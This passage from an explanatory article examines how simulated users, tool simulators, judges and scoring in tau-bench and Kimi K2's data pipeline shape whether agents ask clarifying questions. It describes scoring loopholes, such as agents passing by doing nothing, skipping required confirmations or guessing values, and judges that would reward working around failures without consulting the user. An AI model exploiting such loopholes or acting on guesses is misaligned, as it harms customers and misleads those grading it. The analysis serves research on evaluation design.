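# Simulated users in agent training and whether agents learn to ask for clarification

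## What are simulated users and clarifying questions?

Some companies now use AI agents for customer service. These agents are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can read and change a company's records. Developers train them partly on practice conversations in which a second language model plays the customer.

A customer writes to an online shop, "I'd like to return the water bottle from my last order." The agent opens the order and finds two water bottles, one steel and one glass. It can ask "The steel one or the glass one?" and wait for an answer, or it can pick the steel one, file the return and report the job done. Guessing correctly saves the customer a message, but a wrong guess sends back a bottle the customer wanted to keep, and if the shop accepts only one return per order, the agent can't correct the mistake.

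The customer's message is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do what the customer wants. A clarifying question is, loosely, anything the agent asks before it acts. Whether an agent asks or guesses depends partly on its training. Practice conversations are a slightly odd place to learn this because the simulated customer has a script that usually contains the right answer, and the developers have decided in advance what counts as success. Depending on what they decided, asking may be rewarded, go unrewarded, or even be penalized.

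### The parts of an episode

In this literature, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and exchanging messages with a user. A tool call is a short structured command that names a function and gives the values it needs, such as an order number, the items to return and the account to refund. An episode, also called a rollout or a trajectory, is one complete run of a task, from the user's first message to the score. Customer-service episodes often come with a domain policy, the written business rules the agent must follow. The rule of one return per order comes from the retail policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents.

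A simulated user is a language model prompted to play the person whose task the agent must complete. The prompt contains a hidden instruction, which the agent never sees, describing who the person is and what they want. For example, one instruction by Yao and colleagues describes Mei Davis, a customer who is in debt, sad and very brief in her replies. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent has to get the information it needs by talking to her.

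A language model playing the user might well recite its whole instruction in the first message, so developers add rules against that. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), includes a prompt with such rules that the model's developers used for testing. The simulated user must write one line at a time and give only the information that the current step requires. If the agent asks for something that isn't in the instruction, the simulated user must say it doesn't remember and offer something that is in the instruction. Whoever writes the instruction therefore decides beforehand which clarifying questions can get a useful answer.

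The agent's tool calls also need responses. Yao and colleagues wrote real functions over a small database, so a call to return an item either succeeds or produces an error. Writing such functions for thousands of tools takes a lot of work. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on another open-weight model, lists cost, complexity, privacy and access as the obstacles to building real environments at scale. A common way to avoid these obstacles is to use a tool simulator, a language model that invents plausible results for the calls.

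*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a current pipeline that uses both simulators. The simulated user runs in its own session, where it takes the assistant role and receives the agent's replies as user messages. It never sees the agent's reasoning or tool calls. The tool simulator reads the tool's documentation and the history so far. Before it returns anything, it checks that the required arguments are present, that the agent hasn't made any up and that each has the right type. These checks would stop an agent that tried to file a return without an order number, but not one that returned the steel bottle when the customer meant the glass one, because that call would be well formed.

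The last part produces the score. It can be a program that inspects the result, or a judge, which is another language model that reads the finished conversation. The judge often uses a rubric, a written list of success criteria. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), for example, the judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on eight criteria.

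### Why developers simulate the user

Researchers use simulated users mostly because human participants are expensive. In *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) describe human interaction data as slow and expensive to collect and hard to scale, and they argue that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. The simulated customer in the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues cost about $0.23 per task.

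Developers can also rerun a conversation with a simulated user many times, which they can't do with a human customer. If they give the simulated user the same hidden instruction forty times, they get forty differently worded conversations in which the customer wants the same thing.

Simulated users can also answer questions that nobody asked in the recorded conversations. Suppose a company has thousands of transcripts of human clerks at work, and in one of them the clerk never asked which bottle. If an agent training on that transcript asks the question, the transcript contains no answer. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) made the general version of this argument in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*. They argued that nothing guarantees that the best strategy appears in a fixed set of recordings, while a simulated user can respond to strategies that nobody has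 recorded.

Simulated users are much older than today's language models. They come from research on task-oriented dialogue systems, which book flights or find restaurants through conversation. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave each simulated user a goal, such as finding the address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and a stack of things still to say. Their system trained on about 60,000 simulated dialogues, earning 20 points for each success and losing one for every turn. They then tested it on 40 people, and 145 of 160 dialogues succeeded. This is decent evidence that training on simulated users can carry over to real ones, though the domain was narrow and the system had only a short list of things to ask about.

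Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, did something similar for cinema tickets. They also warned that an agent can learn the errors and loopholes of a simulator built from data, so that false dialogues count as successes. This risk applies at least as much to simulators built from language models, whose resemblance to real users has to be tested.

### How an episode becomes training

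Developers turn finished episodes into a better agent in two main ways.

One is supervised fine-tuning. The developers generate a large number of episodes, have a judge grade them, and discard the ones that fail, a process called rejection sampling. They then train the model to be more likely to write what the agent wrote at each point in the remaining episodes. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes its pipeline as large-scale rejection sampling that supplies data for supervised fine-tuning. The model picks up whatever the agent did in those episodes, including its habits about asking questions. If few of them contain a question, perhaps because the tasks seldom called for one, the model has few questions to imitate. It also learns nothing directly from failures, because an episode in which the agent guessed the wrong bottle is removed from the data if the judge fails it.

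The other way is reinforcement learning, which is closer to trial and error. The model being trained acts as the agent, and each episode ends in a score. Training makes the agent's choices in high-scoring episodes more likely and those in low-scoring episodes less likely. *GLM-4.5* describes a common variant in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt's score with the group average. A wrong guess then makes the model less likely to guess, provided that another attempt at the task scored higher.

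Such training often uses an outcome reward, which depends on the result of the episode and not on the steps the agent took to get there, such as asking a question. If the agent learns to ask, it does so because episodes in which it asked tended to end better than episodes in which it didn't.

Developers can combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *GLM-4.5* reports fine-tuning on episodes that judges had marked successful, and also reinforcement learning in which the agent had to get the full details of its task from a simulated user.

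### Three kinds of question

People use "clarifying question" for several different things, and it's worth pulling them apart because training can treat them very differently.

An elicitation question asks for a required value that the user has not yet given, such as "What's your order number?" The agent often can't get round this one, because the return tool needs an order number and the call fails without it. (Sometimes the agent can look the number up once it knows who the customer is, and then it has no reason to ask.)

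A disambiguating question, such as "The steel one or the glass one?", asks which of several workable readings of a request the user means. Either return would go through in the software, so the agent will ask only if it notices that the request could mean either bottle.

Another type is the confirmation request, in which the agent asks the user to approve a consequential action before taking it: "I'll return the glass bottle and refund your credit card. Shall I go ahead?" The agent may already have understood the request and have every value it needs, but it still needs permission. The retail policy of Yao and colleagues requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before any cancellation, change, return or exchange.

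Older research already distinguished asking the user for a value from confirming it. Schatzmann and colleagues contrast "Where do you want to go?" with "Your destination is New York - is that correct?" In their telephone systems, confirmation mainly guarded against speech recognition errors. For an agent that reads text, confirmation is more a way to avoid doing something the user can't easily undo.

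*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons for an agent to hold back into eight categories. Three of them, a missing parameter, an ambiguous action and high stakes, match the three kinds of question fairly well. Its test has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best of the 17 models tested got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The test accepts a refusal as well as a question, so it doesn't measure asking alone. But an agent that always acts or always holds back would score zero, so the result suggests that telling the two situations apart is hard.

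### When the user has no answer yet

All three kinds of question only work if the user can answer them, and sometimes the user can't. A customer who wants to swap an office chair for "something nicer" may have no preference between mesh and fabric until they see the two side by side.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated user for this situation. Its running example is a person who wants an essay in a "unique tone" and, when the model asks what kind of tone, doesn't know. The simulator stores the person's preferences as a tree running from vague to specific. The simulated user can only talk about the parts it has already discovered, so it can't answer an open question about tone. A draft that is much too personal, though, can lead the user to realise they want something personal but more restrained.

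Kim and colleagues told two models to help users discover what they wanted. Meta's Llama mostly responded with clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and the share of preferences it uncovered on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Alibaba's Qwen offered concrete options instead, and its share on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The open questions failed partly because the simulated users follow a rule that stops them from answering. A study with 75 human participants is better evidence that the approach helps. Participants were more satisfied with the models that Kim and colleagues had trained on this simulator, and finished their writing tasks faster.

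Even in this simulator an answer already exists, because the tree comes from a finished piece of writing or drawing. Kim and colleagues say they model people discovering a preference they were already disposed towards, not people constructing one from nothing. A customer with no leaning either way has no hidden answer for a question to uncover, so an episode with a fixed hidden instruction can't represent that customer.

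### Rewarding one question and ignoring another

Whether training rewards asking therefore depends on the question and the task. In the water bottle example, suppose the hidden instruction says that the customer wants to return the glass one, and the score depends only on the final state of the shop's database. An agent that never gets the order number can't file the return and scores zero, so the score rewards the elicitation question even though nobody grades it directly. Asking which bottle to return also helps, but only because the task's author put two bottles in the order. With one bottle, the question would just make the conversation longer. The confirmation request "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't raise the score, because an agent that asks and hears yes leaves the same database as one that didn't ask. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that under their scoring, an agent can issue a return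 without the confirmation that the policy requires and still get full marks.

Different scoring gives different results. A judge whose rubric lists "gets approval before refunding" would reward the confirmation request. A penalty for every turn, like the one Schatzmann and colleagues used, applies to all questions, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success enough to offset the penalty. Some of these choices seem minor when developers make them. Li and colleagues, for example, counted a dialogue as a failure when no available ticket fit the customer's wishes and the agent correctly said so, because the agent had booked no ticket. They noted that this choice hardly affects comparisons between algorithms. That may well be right, but an agent trained on this score gets no more credit for the correct answer than for booking the wrong film.

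## Which questions does τ-bench reward?

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents, not to train them. But a short program scores every episode as 0 or 1, and a developer could use that score unchanged as an outcome reward. The tasks and scoring code are public, so anyone can work out what an agent gains by asking each kind of question. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 report results on τ-bench or its successor.

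### How an episode runs

The retail half of τ-bench is a mock online shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders in its database. (The airline half works the same way, with flights and reservations.) The agent can access the database only through tools. Some read from it, such as one that looks up an order, and others write to it by cancelling, changing, returning or exchanging something. The agent's prompt contains the domain policy, including how to identify a customer and which orders the shop will take back.

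The simulated customer opens the conversation. At each step the agent either writes a message or makes one tool call. The episode ends when the simulated customer judges that its goal is met and sends a stop marker, or when the agent transfers the customer to a human. By default the public code allows the agent 30 steps, and an episode that runs out of steps scores zero. A question therefore uses one of the 30 steps and carries no other penalty.

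Yao and colleagues define the reward as

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. To get r_action, the program takes a fresh copy of the database, makes the changes that a human annotator listed as correct, and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. The two have to be identical. To get r_output, it searches the agent's messages for strings the annotator listed, typically a price or a total. Some tasks list no strings, and then r_output is automatically 1. Because the program multiplies the two factors, an agent that makes the right change but leaves out a required figure scores zero.

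The simulated customer words things differently on each run, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. For example, an agent that succeeds in three runs out of four has a pass^1 of 3/4. The four runs form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain no failure, so its pass^2 is 1/2, and its pass^4 is zero because one of the four runs failed.

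Pass^k penalizes guessing much more than a plain average does. An agent that picks at random between a steel and a glass water bottle gets a pass^1 of 50% on that task, but a pass^8 of only about 0.4%. An agent that asks which bottle, and does the rest correctly, gets 100% on both. However, pass^k is a way of reporting test results, and an agent trained on r would still get full credit each time it guessed right.

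### Working through the Mei Davis task

Mei Davis's hidden instruction contains her name and zip code, the return and two exchanges she wants, and a direction to mention the return and the exchanges together. If she can have only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

The agent doesn't know who she is at first, and the policy requires it to find her account by email, or by name and zip code, so it has to ask. It can then look through her orders for the one with all three items, so it doesn't need to ask for the order number, which she doesn't have. It finds the cheapest available pet bed and office chair and adds up the savings, which come to $41.64. Returning the water bottle would get her $54.04.

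She can't do both, because the shop accepts a return or an exchange only on an order whose status is "delivered", and filing either one changes the status. The agent is supposed to notice this, tell her, and give her both amounts. She then chooses the return.

The correct database differs from the original by one write, a return of the water bottle from that order with the refund going to her credit card. The agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

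An agent scores 1 if it works out both amounts, files the return without asking the customer which option she prefers, and then tells her both figures. An agent that asked first would get the same score. An agent scores zero if it files the exchange, or if it files the return but tells her only the refund amount. So asking for her preference helps only an agent that would otherwise have chosen wrongly, and she has already given a fairly strong hint by repeatedly asking for the cheapest version. The agent does have to ask for her name and zip code, because it can't get into her account by guessing.

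### What the simulated customer gives away

τ-bench rewards the elicitation questions only because the simulated customer withholds information. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reprints the prompt that causes this. Like the prompt in *GLM-4.5*, it tells the customer to reveal only what the current step needs and to invent nothing. Its example for the second rule is an order number that the customer's instruction doesn't contain.

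*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, kept both rules and made them more explicit. Its simulated customer waits for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it, and treats anything missing from its instruction as unknown. The benchmark also splits each instruction into what the customer knows, what they don't know, and what to do in the conversation. For example, a customer called Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she took on May 10 but doesn't know its number. Asking her for it doesn't help, so the agent has to find it in her past reservations.

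Her instruction also includes answers to questions that its writer expected an agent to ask. She doesn't want travel insurance, she will pay only with one of her certificates, and if the agent asks, she wants a one-way ticket. For unforeseen questions, Barres and colleagues added a rule that the simulated customer sends a marker ending the conversation if the instruction doesn't contain enough information to continue. This could work against an agent that asks a lot, because insisting on an answer might make it fail the episode before it has filed anything, while an agent that guessed would have a chance of passing.

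*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a newer test in which an AI developer has to build a customer-service agent, gives its simulated customers these rules about withholding and inventing information in almost the same words.

### Why few requests are ambiguous

τ-bench compares the final database with one correct version, so each task needs exactly one correct outcome. To get this, Yao and colleagues had an annotator write each instruction, run it with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation, and revise the instruction until it left only one possible outcome under the policy. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked the ones agents rarely solved. Barres and colleagues similarly checked τ²-bench for instructions that were underspecified or allowed more than one solution.

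This removes most, but not quite all, of the occasions for a disambiguating question. The annotators made the hidden instruction unambiguous, but the agent sees only what the customer writes. With the steel and glass bottles, for example, asking which one still helps if the simulated customer leaves the material out of its opening message. Such situations do come up to some extent. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard page from a group that evaluates agents, lists disambiguation among the things the harder airline tasks require.

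Some ambiguity also got into the tasks by accident, and asking may not help with it. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench and found retail tasks in which the customer wants to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. An agent is right to ask which card. But if the hidden instruction doesn't identify the card, a simulated customer that follows its rules can't give a useful answer, and the agent has to guess which card is in the answer key. Training on such a task would reward lucky guesses. Cuadron and colleagues rewrote these tasks. If the new instruction names the card, asking helps when the simulated customer waits to be asked, but is unnecessary when the customer names the card in its first message.

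Researchers who want to study ambiguous requests, which customers presumably make all the time without trying, have added their own. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, uses τ-bench's databases with hand-written openings. In some, the customer refers back to something unclear or makes a request with more than one reading. Two language models and a person checked each opening.

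### Confirmation is required but not scored

Under this formula, an agent can skip the confirmation that the retail policy requires and still earn r = 1, because the customer's "yes" isn't in the database or among the strings that the program searches for in the agent's messages.

Barres and colleagues kept the confirmation rule in τ²-bench and added several kinds of check that a task can use. In one, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether a statement about it is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". A check like this could catch a missing confirmation, but *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the scoring code and found that no task counts these checks toward its reward. The checks that do count cover the state of the database, the tool calls and the listed strings, so more than two years after the original paper, an agent still loses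 no reward directly for skipping the confirmation.

It may lose something indirectly, though, because a customer who hears the wrong plan in a confirmation request can object. An agent that has misunderstood Mei Davis and says "I'll exchange the pet bed and the chair, is that right?" gives her a chance to correct it before the order's status changes.

Cuadron and colleagues tested something close to this. They had a helper model intercept every write, describe it in plain words and ask the simulated customer to approve it. They also reminded the agent of the rules just before each write and trimmed the conversation history. With all three changes, the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking, an open-weight model, rose by 28% in relative terms on the airline tasks and 11% on the retail tasks. The confirmation requests may account for only part of this gain, but the result suggests that they can do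 more good than harm when the agent makes a lot of mistakes.

The same paper examines which deviations from a successful run lead to failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing read. This is partly built into the scoring, since the score depends on the database and reads don't change it. Still, it explains why just before a write is a good time to check with the customer. Writes made up only 14–18% of all steps, so the customer wouldn't have to approve actions constantly.

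A task author can also deliberately reward confirmation. In another task in the public code, Mei Davis wants to return an office chair that arrived with broken pieces. If the agent follows the policy and asks her to confirm, she says she wants to think about it, and then decides on an exchange. The answer key contains the exchange, so an agent that files the return without asking scores zero. The existing formula can therefore reward confirmation, as long as the customer sometimes answers something other than yes.

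### When the customer has tools too

In the original τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer has a broken phone and the agent can't touch it. The customer has 30 tools, half for checking things on a mock phone and half for changing them. It can look at the status bar, switch airplane mode on or off, or take out the SIM card and put it back. It uses a tool only when the agent asks it to, and if the agent asks for several actions at once, it replies that it can only do one at a time.

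With this setup, the simulated customer can answer questions that nobody scripted. In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". His instruction doesn't mention that airplane mode is on or that the SIM card isn't seated properly, because he doesn't know. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated customer runs a tool, reads the result and reports it. Whoever writes a telecom task sets up the faults, and the answers come from the phone's state. This makes it easy to produce many tasks. Barres and colleagues combined a small set of faults into 2,285 tasks and use 114 of them.

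A telecom task counts as solved if the phone ends up in the right condition, for example connected to the network. Diagnostic questions therefore tend to help, since the cause isn't clear from the complaint alone. But an agent could skip the diagnosis, have the customer try every fix it can think of, and get full marks if one of them worked. It would have to be careful with airplane mode, because the customer's tool is a toggle and using it without checking first could disconnect a phone that was fine.

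Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer, to see how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with one. The agent got a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. When it had to work with a customer instead, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. So a fair share of the failures came from the conversation. The agent may have asked poor questions or given confusing instructions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

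The simulated customer caused some of the agent's failures. Human annotators read a sample of conversations and found mistakes by the customer in 40% of the retail ones, 47% of the airline ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most were harmless, but in 12% of the retail conversations, 13% of the airline ones and 6% of the telecom ones, the mistake made the task impossible, for instance because the customer asked for something that contradicted its own goal. An agent in training would therefore sometimes ask the right question, get a wrong answer and score zero.

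### Corrections to the tasks

The answer keys had mistakes too. In one retail task that Cuadron and colleagues describe, the key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy allows exchanges only for a different version. In an airline task, the key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy forbids this when the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems of this sort or ambiguous descriptions. The group now bases its main results on the other 26.

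Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version, and Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, included many such corrections in τ³-bench, which it released in March 2026. According to the blog of Future AGI, a software vendor, that release has more than 75 task fixes, and the 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. Some of the fixes clarify ambiguous instructions. Others specify what the customer should do when the first choice isn't available, which makes the agent's questions more useful. If the agent asks "We can't do that, would you like this instead?", the simulated customer can now answer from its instructions instead of improvising.

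The scorer still accepts some wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 146 airline and banking tasks, using solutions they had made wrong by removing one step or slightly changing one value. It rejected all the wrong solutions on 89 tasks, but only about half on average on another 33. In those 33 tasks, an agent that guesses a single value wrong has a good chance of passing, so it gains less by asking about it.

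An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 airline tasks. The correct solution to these tasks leaves the database unchanged, often because the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the scorer has nothing else to check. An agent that only asked pointless questions would also get full marks, as long as the customer eventually ended the conversation. These tasks are a small part of the benchmark, but they are the only part where the scoring favours an agent that avoids taking action.

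### How scores have changed

The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o, the best model in the original paper, had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. The recent figures in the table come from Princeton HAL and from two sites that collect published results, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* and LLM Reference's *tau-bench*. The tasks have since changed, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

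| Domain | Best score at launch | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, AnotherWrapper) |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 83.1% (best on the 26 clean tasks, Princeton HAL) |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 95.3% (June 2026, LLM Reference) |
| Banking | about 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 38.1% (Kolibri-1, October 2026, LLM Reference) |

Strong agents now rarely fail the telecom tasks, where much of the work is asking the customer to check things. Banking, added in τ³-bench, is harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents, and some of its tools are mentioned only there. Even when Sierra gave the agents the exact documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so the agents often couldn't work out what to do from the rules.

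## What did Kimi K2's data pipeline keep?

It is harder to tell how much asking a question counts in Kimi K2's training than in τ-bench. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, has described how it made K2's practice episodes, but it hasn't published the episodes or the rubrics. Unlike a benchmark, Moonshot also used its grades to choose which finished episodes K2 would learn to imitate.

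### From tool descriptions to finished episodes

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a three-stage pipeline inspired by ACEBench, a test of tool use.

The team first collected descriptions of tools. It took descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. It then used language models to invent over 20,000 more tools. The models started with broad categories such as financial trading or robot control, divided them into specific applications, and created individual tools for each application, describing every tool's inputs and behaviour. Many of the real tools connect to systems that programmers use, such as databases and cloud platforms. The invented ones also cover smart homes, healthcare and legal compliance.

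The team then generated thousands of agents, each made up of a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) and a selection of tools. For each agent, it generated tasks ranging from simple to complex, and gave every task a rubric with success criteria, expected patterns of tool use and checkpoints for the judge.

In the last stage, the agents attempted the tasks. Language models played users with different personas, preferences and ways of talking. A tool simulator answered the agent's calls and kept track of their effects, so if an agent cancelled an order, a later lookup should show it as cancelled. The simulator also varied its results on purpose, and some calls failed or only partly succeeded. A judge then compared each episode with the task's rubric, and the team kept only those that met the success criteria. This produced tens of thousands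 of training examples.

Alongside simulation, the team used real sandboxes that run and test the agent's code, particularly for programming tasks. Episodes like these usually have nobody to answer the agent's questions.

### What the filter does to questions

An episode is kept if it meets the rubric at the end, so asking a question doesn't in itself affect whether it is kept unless the rubric mentions questions. This can still favour asking, but less than it might seem to.

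Suppose a developer generates 1,000 episodes like the water bottle return. In 950 of them the request is clear and, for simplicity, the agent always succeeds. In the other 50, the order contains a steel bottle and a glass one, and the customer hasn't said which one to return. The agent asks in 10 of these and succeeds each time. It guesses in the other 40 and is right in 20. The judge's rubric names the correct bottle, so the judge rejects the 20 episodes with wrong guesses.

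Among the ambiguous episodes, the share with a question has gone up from a fifth to a third. In general, if a share q of the episodes contain a question, and episodes with and without one pass at rates a and g, the share after filtering is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)g)

This is larger than q whenever asking raises the pass rate. But the 20 lucky guesses are still in the data, twice the number of questions, so a model that imitates these episodes faithfully will guess in two out of three ambiguous cases. The filter improves the mix of behaviour on ambiguous requests but makes those requests rarer. They made up 5% of the original episodes and make up only about 3% of the ones that survive, because agents fail on them more often. A developer could correct for this by running more attempts at the tasks agents tend to fail, but the Kimi team doesn't mention doing so.

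If the agent that generates the episodes never asks anything, q is zero and filtering can't raise it, so it matters which model played the agent. For its fine-tuning data in general, the team generated candidate responses with K1.5, an earlier Kimi model, and several in-house specialist models. If those models also played the agent in the tool-use episodes, K2 initially learned its habits about asking from them.

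This all depends on the rubrics. A rubric that requires the agent to "return the glass bottle" filters out wrong guesses. If it only requires the agent to "file a return for a water bottle", every guess passes and the agent gains nothing by asking. A checkpoint like "establishes which bottle the customer means" would also filter out lucky guesses. The judge could apply such a checkpoint because it evaluates the whole episode, whereas τ-bench's program mostly checks the database. A rubric could also penalise questions, for example by requiring the agent to finish without bothering the user.

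Nobody outside Moonshot can tell which of these is typical. According to the report, the filter allows natural variation in how agents complete a task, which suggests that an extra question wouldn't normally disqualify an episode. The rubrics also list expected patterns of tool use, and a strict judge might penalize a detour. But a question to the user isn't a tool call, so an episode could easily include one and still match the expected pattern. The filter probably allowed questions, but there is no sign that it required them.

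### When a simulator accepts a guess

τ-bench's tools reject a made-up order number. A language model that invents tool results might well produce a plausible order to go with it, and the agent could carry on without ever asking for the real number.

The simulator in *K2-Horizon* guards against this by checking for invented arguments. The Kimi team says its simulator keeps state and returns realistic feedback, but doesn't mention such a check. Without one, the judge would have to catch invented values. If the judge missed them, K2 would have learned from episodes in which making up a value worked.

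The Kimi team hasn't published the prompt for its simulated users, and it doesn't mention giving them a rule against volunteering information like the one in τ-bench and GLM-4.5. Talkative personas may have put everything in their first message, but terse ones probably left details out, so the agent should have had at least some occasions to ask for clarification.

It is less clear whether the simulated user's answers affected the grade. The team describes preferences as part of the persona and the rubric as part of the task. Suppose a persona wants refunds sent to a gift card, but the rubric was written without that detail. An agent that asks where to send the refund and follows the answer would get the same grade as one that picks the credit card without asking, even though only the first did what the user wanted.

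The deliberate failures also create occasions for the agent to ask the user. Suppose the return goes through but the refund to the credit card doesn't. A good agent might tell the customer and ask whether a gift card would do. It might also retry, or switch to the gift card without asking. The rubric comes with the task, but the simulator chooses the failure during the episode, so the rubric may not cover it. The judge then has to decide whether an agent that stopped to ask has succeeded. A literal-minded judge would prefer the agent that got the refund done somehow, and filtering with such a judge would teach K2 to work around obstacles without consulting the user. The report doesn't make clear how the judge handled these cases, but this seems like one of the more likely ways such a pipeline could accidentally discourage asking.

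### Imitation or trial and error

The Kimi team describes all this data under supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning came afterwards and used other tasks. The tasks with verifiable rewards cover mathematics, science and logic puzzles, following complicated instructions, staying faithful to the context, programming, and safety. None has a simulated user who needs something done with tools. The closest is the safety training, in which an "attack model" keeps rewriting its prompts to get a harmful response.

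The faithfulness training is somewhat relevant because the team says it matters for tool use over several turns. A trained judge looks for sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support. It could catch an agent that writes "as you asked, I've returned the steel bottle" when the customer never specified steel. But because the judge grades sentences, it wouldn't catch the wrong return itself, which is a tool call.

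Moonshot describes the pipeline a little differently in its launch post on the Kimi blog, saying that it produces high-quality data, "paving the way for large-scale rejection sampling and reinforcement learning". The technical report's abstract also describes K2 improving through interaction with "real and synthetic environments" during a joint reinforcement learning stage. Either phrase could mean that K2 did some trial-and-error learning with simulated users, or just that fine-tuning on this data prepared the model for reinforcement learning on other tasks. The report's detailed account is probably more reliable, especially as the blog post is less precise elsewhere. The post mentions hundreds of agents and thousands of tools, while the report gives thousands of agents and over 23,000 tools.

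This difference affects how often the agent learns to ask, because reinforcement learning uses wrong guesses to make guessing less likely, while filtering only removes them from the training data. In the water bottle example, one pass of filtering raises the share of examples in which the agent asks from a fifth to a third. Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning with the same rubric could push that share close to 100%, provided that the agent asks often enough at the start for the difference in scores between asking and guessing to affect training.

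The team says the synthetic data significantly improved tool use, but it gives no results for a version of K2 trained without that data. K2's scores on τ²-bench fit the claim. On the telecom tasks, where the agent has to get the customer to check and fix things, K2 scored 65.8% and DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model, scored 32.5%. On the retail tasks, K2 scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.1%. Practice with simulated users is a natural explanation for the larger telecom gap, but the gap is only weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

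### A critic that prefers one clear answer

K2 also learned from a reward that is relevant to how a model treats uncertainty, though it doesn't involve simulated users. A program can't check answers to creative writing prompts and open-ended questions, so the Kimi team had K2 judge its own responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a copy acting as critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. The ranking becomes the reward. The critic's main rubrics are published in an appendix to *Kimi K2*, unlike those for the tool-use tasks.

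There are three core rubrics. Under the clarity rubric, a response should be succinct, fully address what the user wants, and offer "a single, well-defined answer" when a choice is expected. Under the conversation rubric, a response gets credit for "using follow-up questions judiciously". Under the third, it should stick to the substance of the request and avoid flattery and commentary on the query itself.

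Suppose a user writes, "Which laptop should I get my sister for college?" One response recommends a laptop and gives a reason. Another asks about the budget and what she's studying. The clarity rubric favours the first, though the conversation rubric somewhat allows for the second. A response that recommends a laptop and then asks about the budget would probably score higher than either. The rule against commentary could also affect how the model words its question. "What's your budget?" is fine, but "Your question is hard to answer without a budget" comes close to analysing the query.

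The set-up may put clarifying questions at a further disadvantage. The benefit of a clarifying question appears in the next response, once the user has replied. As the team describes it, the critic ranks responses to a prompt with no simulated user to reply, so it would have to rank a question without the better answer that the question could lead to.

The team also uses tasks with checkable answers to keep updating the critic during training, so that its judgement doesn't drift. This is sensible for accuracy, but a maths problem with a known solution is normally complete as stated, so a response that asks for more information counts as wrong. If the critic learns anything about clarifying questions from these tasks, it presumably learns to rate them poorly.

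The Kimi team noticed part of this problem. In a short passage on limitations, it warns that the rubrics may favour confident-sounding responses even when the matter is ambiguous or subjective, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. It attributes this to the preference for direct, decisive answers when a user wants a recommendation or an explanation, and to a ban on hedges such as "I might be wrong". But the list of prohibitions just above that passage doesn't include this ban. It has only two entries, one against opening with praise for the user and one against explaining why the response is good. Either the published list is incomplete or the critic applied the second entry very broadly.

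We can only infer how far this applies to tool use, because the critic graded responses to general prompts and the passage on limitations is about overconfident answers, not agents that act without asking. Recommending one laptop when someone asks for a recommendation is also quite different from deciding for a customer which bottle to send back. Still, the same model does both, and a habit of settling ambiguity by committing to one reading could plausibly carry over. Finding out would require measuring how often K2 asks before and after this training, and the team reports no such measurement.

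### The rewards in K2.5

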